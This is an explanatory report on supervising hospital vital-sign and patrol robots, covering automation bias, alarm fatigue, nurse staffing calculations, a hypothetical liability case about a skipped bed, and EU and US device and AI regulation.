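The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can of a job and leave the rest to a human operator, who also has to take over when the automation fails. The operator gets less practice at the job, yet has to do it when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Until then, the operator has to watch a process in which very little happens, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't do this effectively for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely practise.

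In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work, and then the system failed. Those who had worked with automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had used full automation had seen the relevant information but understood it less well than those who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively watching the system's work instead of actively working on the problem themselves.

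If the same applies on a ward, a nurse who takes over 12 patients from a robot at 03:00 could read every value on the chart and still take longer to work out who is getting worse. Having measured some of those patients herself at 22:00 would help. There is little direct evidence from hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that studies rarely discussed out-of-the-loop problems or loss of skill, and that none had tracked them systematically over time.

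### Accepting a wrong answer

There is much better evidence for automation bias. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in a simulated remote monitoring task. Each participant worked through 10 cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

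*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. If performance was the gap between participants' concern for emergency patients and their concern for the others, a drop of more than 100% would mean that they worried more about the patients who were safe. Participants largely followed the AI's prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, and its notes made little difference even when they contradicted the prediction.

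Distrust doesn't fully protect people either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. The true acceptance rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Participants knew the AI was unreliable, since they learned after each case whether it had been right. However, the cases involved diagnosis and treatment, which nurses don't usually decide, so the nurses might do better at spotting an odd vital sign.

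Experience makes clinicians less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

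The size of the effect therefore varies widely with the task and the way the advice appears. A ward may be a harder setting than any of these experiments. Every participant could have found the error by looking at evidence on the screen, whereas a nurse who reads "18 breaths" on a chart has to walk to the bed to discover that the patient is taking 22. In the two experiments with known error rates, the advice was wrong 30% and 52% of the time after any warm-up, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Staff would have far less reason to check a robot that is wrong once in 200 readings.

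### Lessons from heart monitoring

Hospital staff have supervised cardiac telemetry, another kind of automated monitoring, for decades. Electrodes on a patient's chest send the heart rhythm to a central station, where software raises alarms and a technician or nurse watches the screens. Someone else usually has to go to the patient. Telemetry is continuous and the equipment doesn't move around on its own, so it offers no evidence about robots getting stuck, but the steps between an alarm and a response are much the same.

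*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites an analysis by Kukielka and colleagues of 558 reports of telemetry incidents, submitted to Pennsylvania's patient safety database over five years. Human errors, including flat batteries, badly connected leads and poor communication, accounted for 47.1% of the events. Nearly all events that ended in death or severe temporary harm involved a human or procedural failure rather than a fault in the monitoring technology.

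The label "human error" can mislead here. A flat battery counts as human error because someone should have changed it, but a device that warned staff an hour earlier could have prevented the problem. The reports also include only problems that staff recognised and chose to report, so they can't show how often telemetry fails. They are still useful as a list of what can go wrong around a working machine, and most of these problems have an equivalent on a ward with a robot. Staff might forget to add a new patient to the robot's list, forget to charge it, or be away from the desk when an alarm sounds.

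These problems still occur even though they are known. In December 2025, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority described recent reports of transmitters matched to the wrong patient, dead batteries, patients nobody had connected, and unanswered alarms. At least two patients had died.

At the Cleveland Clinic, technicians in a separate building watch the heart rhythms of patients outside intensive care and contact the ward when they see a problem. Each technician watches up to 48 patients. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* (Amuthan, Burkle and colleagues, 2019) reports that the monitoring unit gave accurate and early notice in 79% of emergency team activations. About 42% of the unit's notifications concerned problems such as disconnected leads.

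Cardiovascular Business reports that the emergency team was called to 3,243 patients, but the 79% applies only to the 979 whose heart rate or rhythm had changed in the hour before. It therefore represents about 773 patients, or 24% of all the team's calls. The other emergencies may have involved problems that a heart monitor doesn't show early, such as a fall or a breathing problem. A monitoring robot has the same limit, because it can warn only about what it measures.

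The unit also created a lot of work for ward staff, who had to deal with each notification. According to the Lincoln Daily News, technicians sent more than 410,000 in 13 months, or over 1,000 a day. That is about 530 for each emergency they correctly announced, though many of the others were useful, since reconnecting a lead restores a patient's monitoring.

### Why most alerts are false

A fairly accurate machine can produce mostly false alerts if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 checks, and the patient is deteriorating in 10 of them. The robot has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alert for 9 of the 10. Its specificity is 95%, which means that it correctly stays quiet in 95% of the other 990 checks. In the remaining 5% it raises a false alert, about 50 times. The nurse receives 59 alerts, and only 9 of them are true:

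share of alerts that are true = 9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

Shah and Senapati give a similar figure for real alarms. They cite children's hospital research by Bonafide and colleagues for the estimate that only 10% to 20% of clinical alarms need action. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50 | 15% |
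| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 50 patients in 1,000 are deteriorating | 45 | 48 | 49% |

A small gain in specificity removes most of the false alerts, while detecting the last missed patient barely changes the nurse's experience. Sending the robot only to higher-risk patients helps just as much, but it leaves nurses to monitor the rest.

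If true events are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when specificity is very high. No patient fell in a room while TIAGo was there, so all 14 of its fall alarms in 7,656 inspections were false, even though its specificity was about 99.8%.

The number of alerts also depends on how often patients are checked. A robot that visits 30 patients six times a day takes five and a half days to make 1,000 checks, so the ward in the example gets 10 or 11 alerts a day, which nurses could cope with. If a wearable sensor applied the same test to 30 patients every minute, and each result were independent, it would raise more than 2,000 false alerts a day. A monitoring robot therefore has an advantage over continuous monitoring because it checks less often, but this leaves patients unobserved most of the time.

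In the example, the robot stays silent on about 941 checks, and only one of those silences is wrong. Over time the nurse learns that alerts usually mean nothing and that silence is nearly always right, so the same robot can cause both alarm fatigue and automation bias. Staff who have heard so many harmless alarms assume the next one is harmless too. Shah and Senapati consider this conditioned inattention more dangerous than a deliberate decision to ignore an alarm.

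### Do patients benefit when nurses get the alerts?

Trials of wearable sensors on general wards test whether alerts lead to better care. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent one. Patients on two surgical wards in North Carolina wore a wrist monitor, and each ward alternated between two arrangements every four weeks for a year. In one, alerts went to the nurses' phones and then to other staff if nobody responded. In the other, the monitors still recorded vital signs, but staff couldn't see the readings and only extreme values set off an alarm. Nurses took vital signs by hand every four hours throughout.

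The researchers analysed 798 patients at higher risk of heart problems. Over 48 hours, the median time with blood oxygen below 90% was 70.8 minutes when nurses received the alerts and 103.5 minutes when they didn't. Time with low blood pressure or a fast pulse did not fall significantly. The group whose nurses received alerts had fewer deaths (4 against 7), transfers to intensive care (21 against 31) and rapid response calls (33 against 44), but these differences could easily be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues aren't sure that half an hour less of low oxygen over two days matters to patients.

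Khanna and colleagues also don't know what the nurses did differently. They had planned to measure nurses' responses, but staff hadn't documented them well enough. About the same share of patients received extra oxygen in both groups. The researchers suspect that alerts led nurses to reposition patients, wake them or encourage them to breathe deeply more often. If so, the benefit came from small actions at the bedside, and a ward that used alerts to reduce nurses' visits could lose it.

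Other trials also suggest that continuous monitoring helps patients, but the evidence is not conclusive. Khanna and colleagues describe a Danish trial with 400 patients in which continuous monitoring cut the time patients spent with oxygen saturation below 88% by an average of 47 minutes a day. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports a trial that sent alerts to ward nurses in several hospitals. Three months after surgery, 39.1% of monitored patients had a new disability, compared with 43.7% of the others. But COVID-19 restrictions stopped the trial early, and all 230 monitored patients came from one hospital, so the researchers did not test whether the difference was real. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a planned London trial with 200 patients that will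 compare monitors with and without alerts.

In the North Carolina trial, the multi-hospital trial and the London plan, the sensors add to the nurses' usual rounds. None tests what happens when a machine replaces a round, which is how some wards would like to use a robot. There is also little evidence on AI in nursing more generally. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found only two reports that evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

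In an earlier Cleveland Clinic study cited by Khanna and colleagues, nurses' four-hourly readings missed more than 90% of episodes in which a patient's blood oxygen stayed below 90% for a full hour. A one-hour episode has a one in four chance of coinciding with a reading, so timing alone explains missing about 75%. Nurses may miss some of the rest because taking a reading wakes the patient, who then breathes more deeply. A robot that measures without contact might catch a few more episodes, but it would still miss most of them if it also took readings every four hours.

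### How many robots can one nurse supervise?

Researchers who study remote control of several robots use a simple formula called fan-out:

robots per supervisor = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it before it can work alone again. If each robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, a supervisor can help four others while one runs, and so can supervise five robots.

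TIAGo got stuck about once every 87 minutes of patrol. If staff needed five minutes to free it each time, the formula gives 87 ÷ 5 + 1, meaning one nurse could supervise about 18 robots. This estimate is too high for several reasons.

The formula assumes that the supervisor does nothing else. The nurses in the staffing example can each spare 15 minutes an hour, which cuts the number of robots each can supervise from 18 to four or five. Those minutes also have to cover random checks, doubtful readings and false alerts.

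It also assumes that she can go to the robot at once. If two nurses are each free a quarter of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one is free when the robot gets stuck is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. The other 56% of the time, a nurse has to interrupt a task or the robot has to wait. TIAGo would work for 87 of every 92 minutes, or 95% of its patrol time, if it never had to wait, but only 78% if it waited 20 minutes each time it got stuck.

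Most importantly, the formula covers only failures that someone can see. A robot with a faulty breathing sensor needs immediate attention but appears to need none, so its measured neglect time is very long. A hospital that used error logs to calculate fan-out would therefore get the highest figure for the robots with the worst self-tests.

When planning supervision for a ward with two nurses at night, it is better to start with the number of patients they could take over if the robot failed. Even if a robot rarely needs help, the 24 patients it covers can be more than two nurses could take over.

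### Sending fewer alerts

Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire designed its ward monitoring to interrupt nurses as little as possible. An alarm sounds only when a patient's blood oxygen has been at 80% for 15 seconds, and the nurse's pager goes off after a further delay. In PSNet's *In Conversation with... Susan McGrath, PhD and George Blike, MD* (2023), two of the system's developers compare it to an airbag, which shouldn't open every time the driver brakes. They found that the alarm limits used in intensive care would give each nurse thousands of alarms per shift. A ten-year review found no deaths from opioid painkillers among patients on the system. But McGrath and Blike are describing their own work, and the review doesn't show how many patients would have died without the system.

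An alarm with a lower threshold sounds less often but warns later. In the North Carolina trial, patients typically spent less than three seconds below 80% over two days. Dartmouth's alarm would hardly ever have sounded for them, so it could not have produced the half-hour improvement that came with alerts at 90%. A ward has to choose between early warnings that nurses may learn to ignore and later ones that they will probably answer.

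A monitoring robot can take a second measurement instead of waiting. In the example with 1,000 checks, if the robot raises an alert only when two readings agree, and their errors are independent, false alerts fall from about 50 to 2 or 3, and true alerts fall from 9 to 8. But a thick blanket affects both readings, so the real improvement would be smaller unless the robot waits or measures in another way.

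Alarm limits can also vary between patients. After talking to the nurses, technicians in Cleveland raised the limit for one patient who had frequent but harmless extra heartbeats. Such adjustments remove alerts that staff already know are pointless. Shah and Senapati warn that they can also silence an alarm that matters, so someone should review each adjustment when the patient's condition changes.

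### Checking without seeing the answer

Scheduled manual checks don't depend on an alert or on someone becoming suspicious. They work best when the nurse takes her own reading before she sees the robot's. The record should still keep her first value, because some people in the 2025 X-ray study changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's feedback.

The overnight plan includes three random checks, which take about 15 minutes. If the robot's sensor is wrong at every bed, the first check will probably reveal it. If one reading in 20 is wrong, the chance that the checks include a wrong one is only 14% in one night and 66% over a week. Random checks are therefore good at finding a broken sensor but poor at protecting an individual patient, so for that purpose the nurse should check the patients at greatest risk.

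Checks should cover the alarm as well as the measurements. The pagers in Pennsylvania failed between 7 p.m. and 10 p.m., so a test at the start of the shift would have missed the fault. An hourly test alarm would have revealed it within an hour. Software could send the test and report any phone that fails to receive it.

### Keeping nurses in practice

If nurses measure only the six patients the robot can't measure and do three random checks, they take nine readings in a round instead of 30. Nobody knows whether that is enough practice to maintain their skills. Taking a blood pressure is probably hard to forget, but noticing that a patient's breathing looks laboured may depend on seeing many patients breathe.

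Those observations are also useful to software called CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from signs of worry in nurses' records. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care than patients with usual care. This suggests that nurses' notes contain useful information about who is getting worse, although a transfer isn't a benefit in itself. Nurses will have less to record if a robot replaces their visits.

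*Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a review of nine studies, found that continuous monitoring made nurses feel more secure but reduced their contact with patients and could overload them with data.

The simplest remedy is to alternate human and robot rounds, but each extra round by hand takes 150 minutes of nursing time on the 30-bed ward. It takes less time to give each nurse a different group of patients to measure by hand every night, so that everyone practises regularly. A hospital could check whether skills are declining by having two nurses separately count the same patient's breaths a few times a month and comparing the results.

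### Giving the screen to someone else

A person assigned to monitor patients remotely has time to supervise because watching is their main job. *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* (2017) reports that monitor watchers at one hospital handled 20,775 telemetry alerts in two months and stopped 87% of them from reaching nurses. At the system's average of 5.1 alerts per patient per day, a ward of 30 patients would generate about 153 alerts a day, and about 20 of them would reach nurses.

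The arrangement is expensive. The physician DeWaay reports that the Cleveland study estimated its costs from 5.2 full-time staff for every 48 monitored patients. Covering one seat around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and sick leave. One ward could hardly justify that for one robot, but a hospital with robots on several wards could share a remote monitor. The fan-out formula fits a remote monitor better than a nurse, although the monitor can't free a robot stuck behind a chair.

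A person monitoring patients remotely also faces the problem Bainbridge described, of watching for hours while little happens. Shah and Senapati treat an unattended central station as a major weakness and call for a named substitute during every break or competing emergency. They also propose that a critical alarm left unanswered at the station for 30 seconds should pass to the bedside nurse, then to a second nurse, the charge nurse and the rapid response team. Nobody has tested their proposal as a whole.

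Even attentive remote staff need someone on the ward to answer their calls. In an incident from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Safety Stories* (2018), remote staff recognised an emergency, couldn't reach the ward's nurses by phone and ran to the unit, which worked only because it was close enough. Shah and Senapati cite evaluations in which replacing one-way pagers with two-way devices raised the share of alerts that received a confirmed reply from as low as 19% to as high as 100%.

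### York's guidance on handing over

Each of these remedies helps staff notice a problem, but the robot also has to hand over in a way that gives them time to understand it. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* offers guidance on passing a task between AI and healthcare professionals. It recommends that hospitals define several things in advance, which for a robot that measures vital signs might look like this:

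| What to define | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | The robot may pass it, but a handover is probably coming | Two doubtful readings in a row |
| Hard limit | The robot must never go past it | A third doubtful reading, or any reading 30 minutes overdue |
| Transfer state | What the robot does while it waits for a nurse, and for how long | It continues for up to five minutes and marks its values as unconfirmed |
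| Safe state | What the robot does after the nurse has taken over | It parks but stays switched on, ready to resume |
| Re-engagement | When the robot may start again | It passes a test, and the nurse agrees |
| Audit log | What the nurse needs to see quickly | Each patient's last reliable reading and the reason for the handover |

The soft limit is the most useful addition to the takeover protocol described earlier, because it gives a nurse who has been busy elsewhere a few minutes to look at the patient list before she becomes responsible for it. It adds little burden, because if 5% of readings are doubtful and independent of each other, two in a row will occur in only about one in 17 rounds of 24 patients. A soft limit can't help with a fault that the robot doesn't detect, and York presents no trial of the guidance.

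York also recommends training staff in simulations and then in dry runs on the ward. Most drills will use a robot that stops, since that is easy to arrange. Morey and colleagues argue for testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI, and a ward could do the same by planting wrong values in a practice record. If nurses find only three of ten falsely normal breathing rates during a drill, the hospital should not rely on them to catch such errors at night.

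## Who is responsible, and what do laws and standards require?

The hospital, the manufacturer, the nurse and the physician may each have to defend their decisions when a patient comes to harm, because each controls part of the monitoring. For example, if a drill shows that nurses miss most wrong readings, the hospital may have to justify still relying on nurses to catch them at night. The rules come from separate laws on medical devices, machines and AI. Much of the writing on liability concerns surgical robots, so applying it to a robot on a ward takes some interpretation.

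### The skipped bed

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man is in bed 14, a day after hip surgery. At 22:00 a nurse measures his vital signs, and he scores 2 on NEWS2. The robot is due at 02:00, but a drawn curtain blocks its way. It waits a minute, records the bed as "visited" and drives on. The screen at the nurses' station shows "round complete, 24 of 24". At 06:00 a nurse finds the man pale and confused, with a score of 9. He is bleeding internally and spends a week in intensive care.

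Four parties could have shortened the eight-hour gap. The manufacturer wrote software that counts an attempted visit as a completed one. The hospital had increased the delay before its overdue-reading alert from 30 minutes to five hours because nurses were getting too many alerts. The nurse saw "round complete" and did not open the man's chart, which had an empty space at 02:00. From 02:10 to 03:40 she was with another patient, who was in crisis. The physician saw the man at 23:00, noted that his pulse was rising, and kept his readings at every four hours.

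| Party | What it controlled | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | How the software treats a blocked bed, what the screen displays, what the manual warns about | Design and risk files, software version, earlier complaints |
| Hospital | Choice of robot, alert settings, staffing, training | Contract, history of setting changes, roster, earlier incident reports |
| Nurse | Whether to open the chart or ask for help | Chart access log, alarm log, notes on the other patient |
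| Physician | How often staff or the robot measured the man | Orders and notes from 23:00 |

The robot's visit log is poor evidence here because it contains the same error as the screen. Position data showing the robot two metres from the bed would be better, but only if the robot stores that data and somebody saves it in time.

Even with complete records, the man may struggle to prove that the missed reading harmed him. English and American courts usually ask whether a failure more likely than not caused the harm. If the bleeding was equally likely to start at any moment between 22:00 and 06:00, there is only a 50% chance that it had begun by 02:00, and his readings could have looked normal for a while after that. The rising pulse at 23:00 helps him because it suggests that the bleeding had already started. It also draws attention to the physician's decision.

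### Does the nurse take the blame?

The nurse is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the roster, she saw the screen, and the missing reading was one click away. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers.

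Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to patients by adequately warning the professional who uses its product. If an instruction deep in a robot's manual tells nurses to check every chart after a round, a broad reading of the doctrine could clear the manufacturer of liability. The law professor Frank Pasquale argues against such readings in Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, because they would give companies little reason to improve their products.

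Somebody has to be answerable for each patient, because an alarm addressed to the whole ward may get no response, and a licensing board can question a nurse but not a robot. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, applies this principle to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

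These positions conflict only if being named means taking all the blame. The nurse in the case was named on the roster but had little support, since nobody covered for her during the other emergency, and she had no authority over the alert delay. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, and whom they call next. Such a record would show how little this nurse could have done. It could also count against her on a night when she had time to check for missing readings and the ward's protocol told her to.

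Pasquale proposes basing liability on whether a machine replaces a professional or assists one. If it replaces the professional entirely, the company should face strict liability, meaning it pays for harm even if it was not careless. If it assists, the patient should have to prove negligence but should be able to sue both the company and the clinician. In his example, prescribing software that warns a physician about two drugs assists her, but software that blocks the prescription and cannot be overridden has replaced her judgement.

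A monitoring robot doesn't fit fully into either group. The manufacturer may sell it as an assistant to the nurse, and one ward may use it that way while another uses it to replace night rounds. Strict liability would then make the manufacturer pay for the second ward's staffing decision. But the screen in the case made the round look finished to nurses, so the manufacturer can't claim that the ward alone was responsible for replacing the nurse's check.

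Pasquale also considers the objection that clinicians who get sued will push suppliers to improve. He replies that too few companies sell medical AI and robots for this to work. His reply may be weaker for monitoring robots, because a hospital can buy smartwatches or room sensors instead.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not rely on this distinction. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of negligence. If a manufacturer fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The man in bed 14 would still generally have to show that the defect caused his injury, although courts can ease this burden in technically complex cases.

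Sometimes no single party has failed badly. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, point out that harm can come from interactions between parts that different organisations control. In the skipped-bed case, a 30-minute alert would have made the manufacturer's error fairly harmless, and an accurate screen would have done the same for the hospital's five-hour delay. They suggest "Robo-Terms", standard contract terms modelled on those that settle when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. A hospital's contract could make the manufacturer responsible for readings wrongly shown as complete and the hospital responsible for alerts it delays. Such terms could decide who pays in the end, but they should not limit the patient's right to sue. The proposal is for surgery, and nobody has tested it on a ward.

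### When is a robot a medical device?

The manufacturer's duties depend heavily on what it designed the robot to do. *Definition of medical devices*, from Finland's medicines agency Fimea, reproduces the definition in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating, predicting or monitoring disease. A robot sold to measure vital signs in sick patients is therefore a medical device, unlike one sold to carry linen.

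A product intended to monitor disease can meet the definition even if it neither diagnoses nor treats. This casts doubt on the reasoning in Alter-Ego's registry entry, which put the robot outside device law because it does neither. Listening for the word "thirst" probably doesn't count as monitoring disease, but passing on pain scores to guide treatment could, if the manufacturer intends that use.

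Patrol robots are harder to classify. A manufacturer could describe one as a security aid that finds people on the floor, or as a medical device that detects injuries in patients at risk of falling. A disclaimer in the manual doesn't settle the matter, because sales material also counts as evidence of intended purpose. The European Union's regulation lets the Commission decide whether a disputed product is a medical device. The regulation also forbids misleading claims about what a device does, so a manufacturer should not advertise "continuous monitoring" for a robot that passes once an hour.

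A robot that is a medical device needs a clinical evaluation, a risk management system and technical documentation. Devices that monitor vital signs generally also need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the rules. A hospital that builds its own robot can avoid many of these requirements, but it must justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs.

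If the robot is only a machine, the Machinery Regulation covers its safety. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the older Machinery Directive. A medical robot may also have to meet machinery rules where these are more specific, for instance on moving parts. The new regulation also addresses software and AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* lists automatic collision avoidance and cameras that detect people as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety. Both functions protect people near the robot but do not protect a patient it fails to visit.

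### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act calls the company that develops an AI system and markets it the provider. For a high-risk system, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the robot must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits and detect when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
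- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or override that output;
- stop it in a safe state.

A screen that shows "24 of 24" after 23 readings would probably fail the requirement on detecting problems. The other requirements would have helped the man in bed 14 less. A stop button deals only with collisions, and Choudhury and colleagues' experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection.

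Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for using the robot and monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think the robot presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell staff and their representatives before introducing the robot at work. Article 26 does not specify who should monitor the patients after a suspension, so the ward's takeover plan has to cover this case too.

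The hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. That may be too short for a liability claim. In England, for example, a patient usually has three years to start one. The manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device reaches the market, so a court could have the robot's design files but no log of the incident. If the logs are stored on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may not control them. It should secure access in the contract and save the relevant data as soon as an incident is discovered.

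### Which date applies?

Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on a separate list, such as certain systems in employment and education. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by listed safety laws. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, so the 2028 date applies to a robot that needs a notified body's certificate as a medical device.

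Machines left the main group of products, but medical devices did not. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the medical technology industry had asked for a single route through device law and didn't get it. The resulting timetable for a monitoring robot looks like this:

| Rule | Robot it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | One with a medical purpose | Already applies |
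| AI Act, support for staff's AI literacy | Any robot that uses AI | Already applies |
| Machinery Regulation | One that is only a machine, and some medical robots in part | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Machine with high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |

A hospital could buy a new robot after August 2028 that does not have to meet the high-risk rules, because the rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, if one unit of a model was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots for public hospitals,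 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption could discourage improvements, because a manufacturer that makes a significant change would have to bring the whole robot up to the new rules. A small correction to the "24 of 24" screen probably wouldn't count as significant, but a new model for recognising patients might.

The requirements may also change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit duplicate duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so this change is less likely to affect the hospital's duties than the manufacturer's.

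A reform of device law could go further. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device rules the main framework for medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing redundant requirements. Committee members also want rules on documentation and human oversight for health institutions that use high-risk devices. The reform is not yet law, so a hospital buying a robot now can't be sure which law will apply to it in 2029.

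### The machine that looks for falls

For a patrol robot that is only a machine, the first legal question is whether its fall detection counts as a "safety component". Under the Omnibus, AI counts if it is meant to reduce risks to people's health and safety or if its failure would endanger them, but not if it is used solely for convenience, automation or similar purposes that don't affect safety.

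Fall detection could be classified either way, because its failure endangers patients mainly on wards where nurses have stopped doing their own rounds. The provider determines the system's intended purpose but doesn't control whether nurses keep doing rounds.

A safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Even if a machine meets both conditions, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Article 14 and several of the provider's other duties, but they need not reflect Article 26. From 2028, the AI Act could therefore require a hospital to assign a trained overseer to a robot that takes blood pressure, but not to one that searches for patients on the floor. The hospital's general duty to care for patients safely would still apply to both.

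### Rules in the United States

American law also defines medical devices by their intended use, so a robot sold to detect deterioration is probably one. Congress has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, but not software that analyses signals from a sensor. The FDA would therefore still regulate a program that counts breaths from a radar signal.

Two FDA guidance documents are especially relevant to AI. One, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get planned software updates authorised in advance. The other, a January 2025 draft, recommends what to document over the life of an AI-enabled device, including how users work with it. Neither binds manufacturers, and the draft may change. For the skipped bed, the most useful evidence would come from testing whether nurses notice a missing reading, because a test of sensor accuracy would not reveal the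 problem.

Federal and private rules also affect the hospital. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must have a registered nurse supervise and evaluate each patient's nursing care, even if they use a robot. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, introduced a patient safety goal on alarms in 2014 and expected hospitals to decide which alarms matter most, who may change their settings and who must respond. Under such a policy, someone would have had to approve the five-hour delay. The Joint Commission replaced its patient safety goals with National Performance Goals in January 2026, so hospitals need to check the current manual for alarm requirements.

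State laws have so far dealt partly with how AI presents itself. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars AI agents and other nonhuman entities from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". A broader California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from implying that its advice or care comes from a licensed professional. Both laws can prevent a patient from mistaking a robot for a nurse, but they don't determine whether a robot may take over the 02:00 round. A robot that skipped a bed on that round would not break Oregon's law on titles.

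### Reporting a failure that nobody noticed

The definition of an incident in the European Union's device rules helps the nurse because it includes mistakes in use caused by a device's ergonomic features. If the screen caused her to misread the round as complete, the event is a device problem and not only a nursing error. An incident is serious if it "led, might have led or might lead" to death or a serious deterioration in health, so the manufacturer can't dismiss the case just because the bleeding may have started after 02:00.

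Manufacturers have the main duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, although some countries also require hospitals to report them. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents and less time after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the proposed reform would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days for certain incidents.

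In the United States, hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused to both FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting a malfunction that harmed nobody is voluntary, so if the man in bed 14 had been well at 06:00, staff might never have reported the skipped reading outside the ward.

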